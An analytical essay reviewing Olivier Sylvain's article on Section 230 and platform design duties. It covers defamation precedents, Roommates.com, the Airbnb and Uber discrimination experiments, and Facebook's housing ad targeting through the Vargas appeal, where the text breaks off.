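# Olivier Sylvain's "Intermediary Design Duties" and platform liability for design

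## Section 230 and the claim that platforms are no longer conduits

Section 230 is a 1996 United States law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. If someone defames a neighbour on a message board, the neighbour can sue that person but generally not the company that runs the board.

Olivier Sylvain, then an associate professor at Fordham Law School, had written about equal access to communications networks, and he brought the same concern about who is harmed by a lenient rule to Section 230. *Intermediary Design Duties* (Sylvain, 2018), published in the Connecticut Law Review that March, uses "intermediaries" to mean online services that carry, host or arrange what their users post or trade. It argues that courts protect these services because they see them as conduits that pass along what users say without shaping it. Sylvain wrote that most large services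 no longer fit that description, because they design their sites and apps to draw out particular kinds of content and reuse their users' data in other businesses, above all advertising. He argued that judges should consider both practices, and should keep the protection for services that are passive or that make good-faith efforts to remove illegal material.

### Publishers, distributors and the Prodigy problem

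Section 230, the law Sylvain wanted to change, grew out of libel law. At common law, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had made it themselves. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter is liable along with the letter's author, and naming the author is no defence. Distributors, such as bookshops, libraries and newsstands, are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that they were passing on something defamatory. In the United States, this more lenient rule has constitutional backing. In Smith v. California (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for possessing an obscene book whether or not they knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that sellers who had to inspect every book would stock fewer of them, leaving the public with less to read.

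In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), one of the cases Seltzer sets out for students of internet law in *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a federal court in New York treated an early online service more like a bookshop than a newspaper. CompuServe gave its subscribers access to thousands of information sources, including Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalists that an outside firm wrote and uploaded directly. A competitor of Rumorville sued over several items in the newsletter, including one that described the competitor's product as a "new start-up scam", and named CompuServe as a defendant. The judge compared CompuServe to an "electronic, for-profit library". CompuServe won without a trial because it had no chance to read an issue before subscribers could, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew or should have known about the statements.

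Four years later a New York state court reached the opposite conclusion about Prodigy, a rival service that marketed itself as suitable for families. In October 1994 an unidentified user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, and the firm sued. Users were posting 60,000 messages a day, far too many for staff to read. But Prodigy ran software that scanned for offensive language, issued content guidelines, and let its "Board Leaders" delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain treated these measures as editorial control. He wrote that Prodigy had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of that control and had to accept a newspaper's liability along with them.

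Ain ruled that Prodigy was a publisher, which meant only that it could be liable. The parties settled before any finding of liability, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*. Even so, the two rulings together gave online services a strange incentive to stop moderating. CompuServe reviewed nothing and was safe unless a plaintiff could prove knowledge, while Prodigy tried to remove the worst content and became answerable for whatever it missed. Ain had anticipated this objection and dismissed it, reasoning that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the added risk.

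### Section 230 and the Zeran decision

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden offered an amendment to the telecommunications bill then before the House. By Sylvain's account, its main purpose was to overrule the Prodigy decision. The amendment became law in February 1996 and now appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*.

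Section 230's best-known provision, subsection (c)(1), says that no provider or user of an "interactive computer service", a term broad enough for almost any website, shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". This overrides the result in the Prodigy case, where the service faced liability for posts it had left up. Subsection (c)(2), the Good Samaritan provision, addresses complaints from users whose posts were taken down. It protects services that act "in good faith" to restrict material they consider obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects the material, as well as services that give others the tools to do the same.

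This immunity depends on who counts as an information content provider, which (f)(3) defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Because (c)(1) covers only information from *another* provider, a company that helps to create or develop a post has no immunity for that post. Congress did not define "development". Courts have mostly asked whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, a test they worked out in litigation over the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. Section 230 also does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and in April 2018, a month after Sylvain's article came out, Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims.

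The broad reading of Section 230 that most courts adopted comes from a case about a hoax. On April 25, 1995, six days after the bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He ran a business from home and could not change the number. He called AOL that day, and an employee promised to remove the post but said the company would not publish a retraction. More posts appeared over the following days, and Zeran kept calling AOL. By April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and after an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the message on air, he received many death threats. These are Zeran's allegations, which were never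 tried because AOL won on the pleadings.

Zeran's lawyers argued that AOL could still be liable as a distributor, because Section 230 mentions publishers but not distributors. Distributors are liable if they know about defamatory material, and Zeran had told AOL about the posts. Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson (1997), writing for a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit in *Kenneth M. Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated*, rejected this argument. He reasoned that nobody can be liable for defamation without publishing something, so a distributor is a kind of publisher and the word "publisher" in the statute covers both. He also reasoned that a complaint doesn't change this, because a service that receives one must decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, and Congress had ruled out liability for such publishing decisions.

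Wilkinson also made a practical argument, which has probably done more to preserve the rule than the one about the word "publisher". If services were liable once notified, they would have to investigate each complaint quickly, make a legal judgment and decide whether to keep the post up. Since only keeping it up would carry a risk, they would delete posts on request, whether or not they were defamatory, and there would be less speech. Wilkinson added that anyone who disliked what someone else had written could allege libel at no cost. Services would also moderate less, because looking for bad material would only give them knowledge that plaintiffs could use against them.

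Seltzer observed that courts have almost universally followed this reading. A California appeals court held that distributor liability had survived Section 230, but the California Supreme Court reversed it in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006). Sylvain gives examples of where courts have since applied the immunity: Google was not liable for fraudulent ringtone advertisements that third parties ran on its pages, and an appeals court threw out a suit against the classified-ads site Backpage over posts that advertised minors for sex.

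Wilkinson's reasoning is strongest when the complaint concerns individual messages, which arrive by the million and which nobody at the company chose. It is much weaker for complaints about a feature of the service itself, such as whether users must show their names. The company makes that decision once and can study the effects for as long as it likes.

### Moderation and design

Sylvain builds his factual case on such features. He grants that the old view of platforms as conduits is partly right. He writes that YouTube is still "mostly a disinterested repository" for whatever people upload, although its staff review videos that users flag and its software checks uploads against copyrighted works. Reddit, which had long prided itself on leaving its users alone, closed five abusive forums in 2015 and by 2017 had a written policy against harassment, incitement and "involuntary pornography".

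All of this is moderation, which mostly happens after a user posts something and somebody objects. Design decisions come earlier and determine what form a post can take, who will see it and how long it will last. Twitter limited posts to 280 characters and let users quickly share each other's messages, while Medium, which Twitter's founders also owned, allowed long essays. Snapchat and Confide made messages vanish after a short time, which leaves less of a record of illicit conduct and so, Sylvain argues, encourages people to send provocative or embarrassing things. Anonymous accounts free people to say what they would otherwise keep to themselves, including both unpopular opinions and abuse. In his view, a company that chooses such features while professing indifference to content does so with the "knowing expectation" that some of the content will be illegal. He adds that many services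 use user data in separate businesses, as Facebook did when it let advertisers choose audiences by "ethnic affinity".

The evidence on anonymity and disappearing messages is thin. Sylvain cites a Pew survey in which almost three-quarters of adult internet users had witnessed harassment online, but that figure doesn't show what causes it. He concedes in a footnote that it is unclear whether people behave online in ways they rarely would in person.

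Names and photographs on profiles make a better test because researchers had run experiments on how people respond to names. They also complicate the account because the harm here comes from too little anonymity. Airbnb, a short-term rental marketplace, shows hosts a guest's name and often a photograph, hoping to build trust between strangers. The host can then turn the guest down.

### What the Airbnb and Uber experiments found

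Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, created twenty Airbnb guest accounts that had no photographs and were identical except for the name. Ten had distinctively African American names and ten had distinctively white names. In July 2015 the researchers used these accounts, chosen at random, to send one message each to roughly 6,400 hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington. Each message asked about a weekend roughly eight weeks away that the site listed as available. Hosts accepted about 50% of the guests with white names and about 42% of those with African American names. The gap varied little with the host's race or sex, the price, or whether host and guest would share the property. It disappeared among hosts who had recently had an African American guest, so a subset of hosts probably accounts for most of it.

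Edelman and colleagues warn that a name can suggest class as well as race. Their experiment also provides no evidence about photographs, because their accounts had no pictures. On photographs, Sylvain relies on a report that Airbnb commissioned from the civil rights attorney Laura Murphy, which he says is not an empirical study of racism among hosts.

Sylvain's account of the Uber evidence combines findings from two cities. He writes that African American passengers in Seattle waited up to 35% longer for Uber cars than white passengers did, and attributes the delay to drivers who cancelled once they learned the passenger's name. For their 2016 working paper, *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues sent passengers to hail nearly 1,500 rides in Seattle and Boston, and they did find waits up to 35% longer in Seattle. But Urbanism Next's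 summary of the working paper shows that the cancellations were in Boston. Uber drivers there cancelled more often on passengers who used African American-sounding names, and in low-density areas men with such names were more than three times as likely to have their ride cancelled. The 2020 journal version by Ge, Knittel and colleagues, *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, describes nearly 1,000 rides in Boston and reports that the cancellations did not make waits for Uber measurably longer. The cancellations are therefore a firmer finding than the 35% figure, which comes from the working paper.

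In both markets a person discriminates, by declining a guest or cancelling a ride, but the design shows that person the name and gives them a chance to act on it. Edelman and colleagues hold Airbnb's design partly to blame, and point to Expedia, Amazon and eBay, where sellers in effect agree in advance to take any buyer. In a separate commentary, *Discrimination Against Airbnb Guests*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky noted that Airbnb already hid hosts' email addresses and telephone numbers to stop guests from avoiding its fees, but left names and photographs visible. The experiment by Edelman and colleagues varied the names but not the website, so their claim about design rests on a comparison with other businesses, some of which sell goods such as books rather than stays in a person's home.

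*Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination* (Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2024) later reported an experiment with two changes to the design of Uber's app. The app normally shows drivers a passenger's rating before they accept a ride and the name only afterwards. Showing the rating in larger type eliminated the racial gap in cancellations, but showing the name from the start made little difference. This supports Sylvain's general proposition well, because a change of type size altered how drivers treated black passengers. It also suggests that judges, like anyone else, may find it hard to predict which feature causes harm.

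There is a fair case that a platform bears some responsibility, since it chose the feature, only it can change the feature, and it can foresee the result once studies like these are published. Legal responsibility requires more. Edelman and colleagues report that, in the prevailing view among legal scholars, antidiscrimination law probably does not reach many of the small landlords on Airbnb. If a host's refusal is lawful, there is no violation for Airbnb to share in, and repealing Section 230 would make no difference. According to Pozen (2018), in *Intermediary Immunity and Discriminatory Designs*, an introduction to a set of essays responding to Sylvain, the internet-law scholar Daphne Keller raises a broader doubt about whether Section 230 is an important cause of much of the discrimination Sylvain describes.

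The statute's wording is a further obstacle. A service loses its immunity under (f)(3) by helping to create or develop *information*. The name on a guest's profile is accurate and lawful, and the experimenters counted refusals and cancellations. For their results to support liability for Airbnb or Uber, Sylvain must read "development" to make a company that arranges how users present themselves partly responsible when other users act unlawfully on that information.

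## How the article reads the statute and Roommates.com

Sylvain makes two legal arguments for that result. The first is that courts misread Section 230 from the start and extended it to services Congress never meant to protect. The second is that the courts' own reading, as developed in Roommates.com, already allows judges to examine design.

### Four premises about the text

Sylvain reads Section 230 as protecting services that try in good faith to screen out objectionable material. Some of the best arguments for and against that reading appear in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, decided by eleven judges of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Chief Judge Kozinski (2008) wrote for eight of them, and Judge Margaret McKeown dissented in part, joined by two colleagues. Sylvain's premises and the answers to them follow.

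1. The phrase "publisher or speaker" comes from defamation law, so (c)(1) should cover injuries to reputation and little else. Sylvain points out that the phrase has no role in a claim for fraud or unfair competition. He is not wholly confident of this premise, since he concedes in a footnote that "speaker" is not tied to defamation doctrine. Courts have applied (c)(1) to fraud, contract and negligence claims as well, and Zeran folded distributors into the word "publisher". The list of exceptions also tells against him: Congress would hardly have needed to exempt intellectual property law from a provision about reputation.

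2. The heading of subsection (c) promises protection for "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening. In the parable, two travellers pass a wounded man and a Samaritan stops to help him. Sylvain complains that the law now protects the passer-by as fully as the helper. McKeown answered that the operative words are broader than the heading. Kozinski was friendlier to Sylvain's view, and wrote that overruling the Prodigy decision seemed to be "the principal or perhaps the only purpose" of the section. But a broad immunity serves that purpose too, because it removes the penalty for moderating, even if it offers no reward.

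3. A specific provision should prevail over a general one. Sylvain would treat (c)(1) as a definition of who is eligible for protection and (c)(2)(A) as the rule that says when they get it. Judge Frank Easterbrook had floated a similar idea in Doe v. GTE (2003), where he observed that services with equal protection either way would "take the do-nothing option", since precautions cost money. Sylvain counts GTE among the cases that declined this reading, but Easterbrook left the question open because the plaintiffs had no claim under state law anyway. The Ninth Circuit did answer it, in Barnes v. Yahoo (2009). It treated (c)(2) as an additional shield, which even a service that helped to develop the content can use when someone sues over its removal. If so, the two provisions do not conflict, and a canon for resolving conflicts has nothing to resolve.

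4. Congress does not "hide elephants in mouse holes", a maxim of the Supreme Court, and would have spoken more plainly had it wanted so large a change. The reply is that "no provider or user" is fairly plain. McKeown also cited a 2002 House committee report which approved of the way courts had read Section 230, naming Zeran and a negligence case. A later committee's opinion is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1996, though it does suggest that the courts had not taken Congress by surprise.

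Sylvain's reading gives (c)(1) too little effect. Prodigy was sued over posts it had left up, so its protection would come from (c)(1) rather than (c)(2). The conferees used the language of (c)(1) in their report on the bill, condemning decisions that treated services as "publishers or speakers of content that is not their own". Sylvain can point to the words that follow, "because they have restricted access", since they describe a service that had at least tried to moderate content.

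Sylvain's own proposal also needs (c)(1). He would keep the immunity for "true passive conduits", but a service that passes everything along has taken no good-faith step to screen content, so (c)(2)(A) doesn't protect it. Only (c)(1) could protect it, but he treats (c)(1) as only a definition.

Justice Clarence Thomas later gave the narrower reading some support. In a 2020 statement accompanying the Supreme Court's refusal to hear Malwarebytes v. Enigma Software, he too described (c)(1) as definitional, doubted that it had abolished distributor liability, and criticised courts for applying Section 230 to product-defect claims. But he wrote only for himself, and he still read (c)(1) as protecting a company that hosts or transmits what others write. Sylvain has a more promising argument from the word "development", on which Roommates.com is the leading case.

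### The menus and the empty box

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one, and had about 150,000 active listings. Users had to create a profile before they could search or post. By Kozinski's account, subscribers had to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and then say what they wanted in a roommate on the same three points. They chose their answers from drop-down menus. A person looking for a room could choose to live with "Straight or gay" men, only straight men, only gay men, or "No males".

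Two fair housing groups sued Roommates.com. The federal Fair Housing Act forbids statements about the sale or rental of a dwelling that indicate a preference based on race, sex, family status or certain other characteristics, and California law adds sexual orientation. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred the federal claims and dismissed them without considering whether the site had broken housing law.

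The Ninth Circuit considered the site feature by feature. Roommates.com had written the questions, so it had no immunity for asking them, which the dissenters did not dispute. Immunity for the answers was harder to decide because users chose them. Kozinski held that a user and a website can both be providers of the same information, and that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Roommates.com had done so by requiring users to answer and supplying the only permitted answers. He compared the site to an estate agent who tells customers to say whether they are Jewish or find another broker.

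The site then used the answers to filter the listings it emailed to users and showed in search results. A gay man received no emails about rooms whose owners would accept only straight men, straight women or lesbians, and a parent received none about rooms whose owners wanted no children. Kozinski refused immunity for both the email and search systems because the company had chosen the criteria and the housing groups alleged that hiding the listings was itself unlawful steering.

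The registration process ended with an empty box for "Additional Comments". The company kept its immunity for what subscribers wrote there, although it included some of the ugliest material on the site. One subscriber wrote that they were "NOT looking for black muslims". Roommates.com published the comments as written and gave no guidance on what they should contain. The housing groups argued that the earlier questions had primed people to discriminate. Kozinski thought any such encouragement was "extremely weak", and said courts should resolve close cases in favour of immunity, or websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

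He gave other examples to show where immunity ends. A search engine is a neutral tool even when somebody types "white roommate" into it. An editor who corrects the spelling of a libellous message keeps immunity, but one who deletes "not" from "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the edit created the libel. A dating site may offer menus for race and religion, since people may lawfully choose their dates on those grounds.

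McKeown thought the test was circular, because immunity matters only when someone alleges that something is unlawful, yet the majority decided immunity by asking whether the site had contributed to the unlawfulness. Under that test, a site could lose its protection for a menu asking a user's sex but not for one asking the user's city, though the design is the same. She also noted that the statute's definition of covered services includes providers of software tools that "filter", "analyze" and "organize" content, a description that fits matching roommates. Kozinski replied that a judge need only look at what the plaintiff alleges, without deciding whether the allegation is right. The two also disagreed about how the site worked. McKeown described the preference questions as optional, while Kozinski wrote that, apart from the comments box, the plaintiffs were not suing over anything optional.

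### Why the dating questionnaire was different

Five years earlier, the same court, the Ninth Circuit, had protected a website with a much longer questionnaire in *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, Inc.* (2003). Someone in Berlin had used the dating site Matchmaker to impersonate the actress Christianne Carafano. He chose sexually suggestive answers to the site's multiple-choice questions, added public photographs of her, and set up an email address whose automatic reply gave out her home address and telephone number. She received sexually explicit messages and threats against her and her son.

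The trial court denied Matchmaker immunity because the company had provided part of the profile, but ruled for it on other grounds. The appeals court held that Matchmaker was immune. According to Stanford CIS (2003), an internet-law centre, the appeals court reasoned that a standard questionnaire helps a site compile large amounts of data, which the court considered necessary for the internet to keep growing.

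In Roommates.com, Kozinski kept the result of Carafano but withdrew some of its language, which had suggested that a dating site could never be liable for a profile because a profile has no content until a user creates it. He explained the result more narrowly, saying that the questions on Matchmaker, the dating site, did nothing to make the impostor's statements false or more damaging. In Roommates.com, by contrast, picking an answer from the menu was the alleged violation.

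Sylvain writes that the difference depends on how "essential" the service is to the illegal conduct. That test is looser than Kozinski's, and it does not fit the facts of Carafano. The profile would not have existed without Matchmaker, so the site was essential to the hoax in any ordinary sense, yet it won. The word "essential" comes from the Carafano opinion, which used it to describe the content the user had supplied.

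### Roommates.com wins in the end

The 2008 ruling did not decide whether Roommates.com had done anything illegal. On remand the trial judge found that it had, ordered it to stop, and awarded the housing groups $494,714.40 in legal fees. The company appealed again, and Kozinski (2012), writing for a three-judge panel in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com, LLC*, ruled in its favour.

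He held that the Fair Housing Act does not apply to the choice of a roommate. The Act covers the sale or rental of a "dwelling", which he read as an independent living unit. He doubted that part of a home could count, asking whether a dwelling could be "a bottom bunk and half an armoire". He admitted that the wider reading was possible but said it would raise serious constitutional doubts, because the Constitution protects people's choice of intimate relationships and few relationships are closer than those between people who share a bathroom and a kitchen. Since subscribers could lawfully pick roommates by sex or family status, Roommates.com broke no law by helping them do it. He read California's statute the same way, but Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented on that point.

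Sylvain's article misreports the Roommates.com litigation. A footnote says the trial court found no violation on remand, but that court did find violations, and the appeals court overturned its decision. More seriously, Sylvain writes that every response Roommates.com collected was illegal, and that the courts refused immunity because the company had "violated public law". The Ninth Circuit had held six years before he published that the company had not broken the law.

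After a company loses its immunity, the plaintiff still needs a law that forbids what the company did, and the housing groups in Roommates.com turned out not to have one. But losing immunity is expensive, so companies have reason to care about it even when they expect to win on the merits. The suit began in 2003 and the company did not win until 2012, although Kozinski had written in 2008 that Section 230 should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles".

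### What the company knew and what the user intended

Sylvain suggests that Roommates.com's designers left race out of their menus because they suspected that asking about it would be illegal. He would like courts to ask what a company knew when it designed a service, and he finds some encouragement in FTC v. Accusearch, a 2009 decision by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit.

Accusearch sold personal information, including confidential telephone records. It charged customers a search fee and hired outside researchers, knowing that they got the records through fraud or other illegal means. The Federal Trade Commission sued it for unfair trade practices. The court defined development as drawing something out and making it "visible, active, or usable". It held that a service is responsible for offensive content only if the service "specifically encourages development of what is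 offensive" about that content. Accusearch met that standard because its business was obtaining protected records.

Sylvain reads the Accusearch decision as a sign that knowledge may help make a contribution material. That may be right, but the company knew about particular unlawful acts that it had paid for. A company that offers anonymous accounts knows only that some users will probably abuse them. One judge in Accusearch thought the case was not about publishing, because the duty to avoid unfair business practices applies whether or not a company publishes anything.

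Doe v. MySpace (2008) is a much worse precedent for Sylvain. A girl whom the opinion calls Julie falsely told the social network MySpace that she was eighteen. MySpace automatically made the profiles of users under sixteen private, so her false age left hers open to everyone. A nineteen-year-old man contacted her through the site and sexually assaulted her when they met. She and her mother sued the company for negligence, arguing that it should have had basic safety measures to protect minors. The Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal because it saw their claims as an attempt to hold MySpace liable for publishing what Julie had posted.

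Sylvain objects that MySpace knew the risk. About 22% of its users were minors, many lied about their age, and the privacy setting showed that the company understood the danger. He contrasts this with copyright law, under which a service must remove infringing material once it knows of the material or of facts that make the infringement apparent. The comparison shows that such a rule is workable and that Congress knew how to write one, as it did for copyright in 1998, two years after passing Section 230 without one. Later plaintiffs have had more success by arguing, as in Lemmon v. Snap (2021), that a claim about design does not treat the company as a publisher.

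An intermediary may also lack immunity if it publishes something the user did not mean to have published. In Batzel v. Smith (2003), Robert Smith, a building contractor, emailed a network that tracked stolen art to say he suspected his client, Ellen Batzel, of owning paintings looted by the Nazis. Ton Cremers, who ran the network, made small edits and sent the message to its mailing list. Smith said he had never expected that. The Ninth Circuit held that selecting and lightly editing a message is not development. But it sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether a reasonable person in Cremers's position would have thought Smith was offering the email for publication. If not, Smith had not "provided" it as the statute uses the word, and Cremers would have no immunity.

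Sylvain takes from this a duty to respect users' expectations, which he hopes to apply to companies that put personal data to new uses. The principle is attractive, and the statute's text supports it better than it supports his argument about knowledge, because (c)(1) protects only information that someone else has "provided". But one private email is very different from the statistical reuse of millions of people's data, where the company may never publish any individual's words.

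### Encouragement, compulsion and design

Jones v. Dirty World (2014) sets the strictest limit on Sylvain's extension of Roommates.com. Dirty World ran a gossip website that published stories from anonymous users, and Sarah Jones sued over posts about her. The trial court refused immunity because the site invited "invidious postings", added its own comments and urged others to respond in kind. The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that a site loses immunity only if it materially contributes to what makes the posts unlawful. It rejected encouragement as a test, partly because that would discourage websites from carrying reviews and comments. If a site that solicits gossip and joins in keeps its immunity, a site that merely allows pseudonyms or deletes messages after a day should keep it too.

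The Ninth Circuit left a little more room for liability based on design. Kozinski told website operators that they would be immune if they "don't encourage illegal content, or design [their] website to require" it, which makes encouragement a separate way to lose protection. He also said the suit was about the "predictable consequences" of the site's design. But he was referring to a design that solicited and enforced housing preferences, and he had just held that a general invitation to comment was not enough to lose immunity.

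Early readers interpreted the decision narrowly. DMLP's *Roommates.com*, a 2008 commentary from the Digital Media Law Project, said the ruling on profiles rested on the site requiring the information and offering a limited set of answers. It compared the comments box to the classified-ads site craigslist, which the Seventh Circuit had just protected from a suit over discriminatory housing notices written by its users.

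This reading explains the ruling on the profiles well, but not quite the whole decision. Roommates.com also lost immunity for its search and email systems, which used people's answers to determine which listings they saw. The case therefore supports a somewhat wider rule than one about compelled answers. Under that rule, a company loses immunity for a feature that itself supplies or carries out the alleged violation. The case does not support a general rule that a company loses immunity for whatever its design makes likely. Kozinski said that a housing site whose users set their own email filters would be immune even if some used them to exclude people by race, so long as the site did not require discriminatory criteria.

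Airbnb looks more like that site than like Roommates.com. It shows hosts a guest's name, but it does not ask hosts which races they prefer or hide their listings from guests of other races. A court that applied Roommates.com as written would probably treat the name as neutral information and a host's refusal to accept the guest as the host's own act. Sylvain's argument could succeed on those facts only if judges also treated foreseeable misuse as the designer's contribution, which neither Kozinski's opinion nor Dirty World does.

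## The proposed limit on immunity, tested on Facebook's housing advertisements

Sylvain's central proposal goes well beyond Roommates.com. He would have courts protect a service from liability for its users' conduct only to the extent that it is a true passive conduit or takes good-faith steps to remove or block illegal content. He would also deny immunity when a company processes and publishes user data in "ancillary or secondary markets" in ways from which its users "do not knowingly or directly benefit". An ancillary market is a second business that uses data people gave the company for some other purpose, and his main example is targeted advertising. He expects that services that only connect people would keep their immunity and that Facebook and Airbnb would probably lose theirs.

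### What the rule leaves open

It is unclear how the proposal's credit for good-faith moderation fits with its bar on reusing data. Facebook removes a good deal of illegal material, which ought to count as good faith. Sylvain still expects it to lose immunity, so the bar must override the credit. But he leaves the bar out when he restates the proposal in his conclusion.

Sylvain also does not say how much immunity a company would lose. Suppose a user of a social network libels a neighbour, and the network sells targeted advertising that has nothing to do with the post. A broad reading of the bar would let the neighbour sue the network. That reading would apply to almost every service funded by advertising, including small forums, and would bring back the problem Wilkinson described in Zeran, where companies delete whatever anybody complains about. The words "only to the extent" suggest a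 narrower reading, under which a company loses immunity only for claims about the reuse itself. Sylvain probably meant the narrower reading, which is much easier to defend.

Despite the article's title, Sylvain sets no standard of care for a company that loses its immunity. In a footnote he mentions product liability law, which does have such standards, but says he offers no "meaningful comparison" with it. The duties must therefore come from other law.

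The rule also handles the eliciting and reuse of data better than it handles amplification, a service's decision to show a post to many more people. A feed that sends a libellous post to a million users is using their data to run the service they signed up for. Sylvain discusses recommendation systems, but his bar on ancillary markets would not apply to that feed.

His legal argument for the bar is that analysing people's behaviour produces new information for a different set of customers. He cites Fraley v. Facebook (2011), in which users complained that Facebook had turned their names, photographs and "likes" into advertisements without their consent. A federal trial court in California rejected Facebook's Section 230 defence because the company had transformed users' actions into a commercial endorsement. Fraley is a good precedent for cases where a company displays a user's own face or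 words, but in targeted advertising the company displays the advertiser's message and uses the data only to decide who sees it.

### Suing on behalf of the public

Sylvain also makes an argument about "public duties". Civil rights groups brought the Roommates.com case and a federal agency brought Accusearch, so neither suit came from someone injured by a particular user. He thinks the plaintiffs stood in for the public, and he borrows the legal scholar Jack Balkin's phrase "algorithmic nuisance" for computing that places unjustified burdens on outsiders. He thinks a service should have no immunity when its conduct violates "manifest public law".

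The statute makes no such distinction. Civil rights law is not among its exceptions, and a civil rights lawyers' group lost to craigslist when it sued under the Fair Housing Act. That case and Roommates.com both depended on who had written the disputed words, and the plaintiff's identity made no difference.

Public plaintiffs matter more because someone whom a landlord has excluded from an advertisement's audience never sees it, and so has no reason to complain. But an agency can investigate, and a fair housing group can run tests. Sylvain made part of this point in a companion essay, *Discriminatory Designs on User Data*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2018. He noted that the Ninth Circuit had let the housing groups sue Roommates.com because investigating the site had drained their resources.

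### How a landlord could exclude a group

Facebook's advertising system made this kind of hidden exclusion easy. Its software sorted users into categories for advertisers based on the groups they joined, the pages they followed and what they "liked". For a time, these categories included "ethnic affinity". Facebook did not ask users their race, and a person of any background could in theory land in any affinity group. Advertisers built an audience by choosing which categories to include and exclude. A landlord could exclude the African American group, whose members would not see the advertisement and might never learn that the flat was available.

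The news organisation ProPublica reported in October 2016 that advertisers on Facebook could exclude users by race. Facebook renamed the targeting category "multicultural affinity", barred its use in advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, and required advertisers to certify that they obeyed the law. In November 2017 ProPublica reported that landlords could still exclude users by race.

Sylvain fairly presents the case for immunity, which begins with the point that an affinity is not the same as a race. Facebook did not require users to disclose forbidden information or advertisers to express forbidden preferences, and it let them decide how to use the tool. Most uses were harmless, such as a publisher of Urdu books trying to reach people interested in Pakistani culture, or a company that makes hair products for black women trying to reach black women.

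Sylvain argues against immunity on the ground that Facebook's contribution was "indispensable". The company's algorithms created groups that nobody could discern before, and a landlord could hide a racial motive by using a category built from apparently non-racial data. Facebook also took the data from one service and used it in another, for purposes its users might not have foreseen. He calls the resulting responsibility "design liability", to distinguish it from the liability of a publisher or distributor.

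The argument from indispensability is too broad, since Matchmaker was equally indispensable to the hoax in Carafano. Sylvain's stronger argument is that Facebook made the category. Facebook supplied the label, decided who belonged under it, and gave the landlord a control for excluding those people, whereas Airbnb passes on a name that the guest supplied.

### The settlements and Vargas

Users and civil rights groups sued, and Facebook replied that its platform was a "neutral tool". In March 2019 Facebook settled five of the cases and agreed to bar the use of protected categories in advertising for housing, employment and credit. Sylvain disclosed in *Platform Realism, Informational Inequality, and Section 230 Reform* (2021) that he had been a consultant in one of the five cases.

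The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with discrimination the same year. The federal suit of June 2022 resulted directly from that charge, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Files Lawsuit Against Meta and Outlines Proposed Settlement Structure* (2022). The Justice Department alleged that Meta, as Facebook's parent company was by then called, had encouraged advertisers to choose audiences by race, sex and other protected characteristics, which is essentially Sylvain's example. It also challenged a tool, "Special Ad Audience", that searched for users who resembled a group the advertiser had picked, and that allegedly took race, religion and sex into account. It further alleged that Meta's delivery algorithm relied partly on such characteristics when it chose which members of an advertiser's audience would receive a housing advertisement.

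The allegation about delivery goes beyond Sylvain's example. Even if a landlord asked for a mixed audience, Meta's software might still send the advertisement mostly to white users. Meta could hardly argue then that the advertiser chose that audience.

Meta settled on the day the government sued, so no judge ruled on Section 230. It agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing, not to offer housing advertisers options that describe protected characteristics, and to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also had to build a system to reduce the gap between the audience an advertiser chose and the people who received the advertisement. The parties agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, and the Justice Department said court oversight would run until June 27, 2026. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook,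 Inc* case page, an outside reviewer had issued five reports on Meta's compliance by the end of 2024.

A private suit by Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent, did produce a ruling. In early 2019, while looking for a flat in Manhattan, she sat beside a white friend and both searched Facebook Marketplace with the same criteria. By her account, the friend saw more housing advertisements, in places Vargas would have preferred. Judge William Orrick dismissed the case in 2021 because he found the alleged injury too speculative. He also found the tools neutral because their use was "neither mandated nor inherently discriminatory", as quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Discrimination Claims Over Former Ad-Targeting Options*. In *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads*, the internet-law professor Eric Goldman (2021) predicted that on appeal "anything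 could happen".

In the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), two of three judges reversed. They held that the plaintiffs were suing Facebook as a "co-developer of content", because it had created the categories, assigned users to them and provided menus for excluding people. Facebook tried to distinguish Roommates.com in three ways:

- It did not make users disclose most of the characteristics. The judges answered that it did require age and gender, and that inferring the rest made it more of a developer, since its algorithms found out things that users had not meant to reveal.
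- It did not make advertisers discriminate. Roommates.com had not done so either, the judges said, since users of that site could choose "straight or gay".
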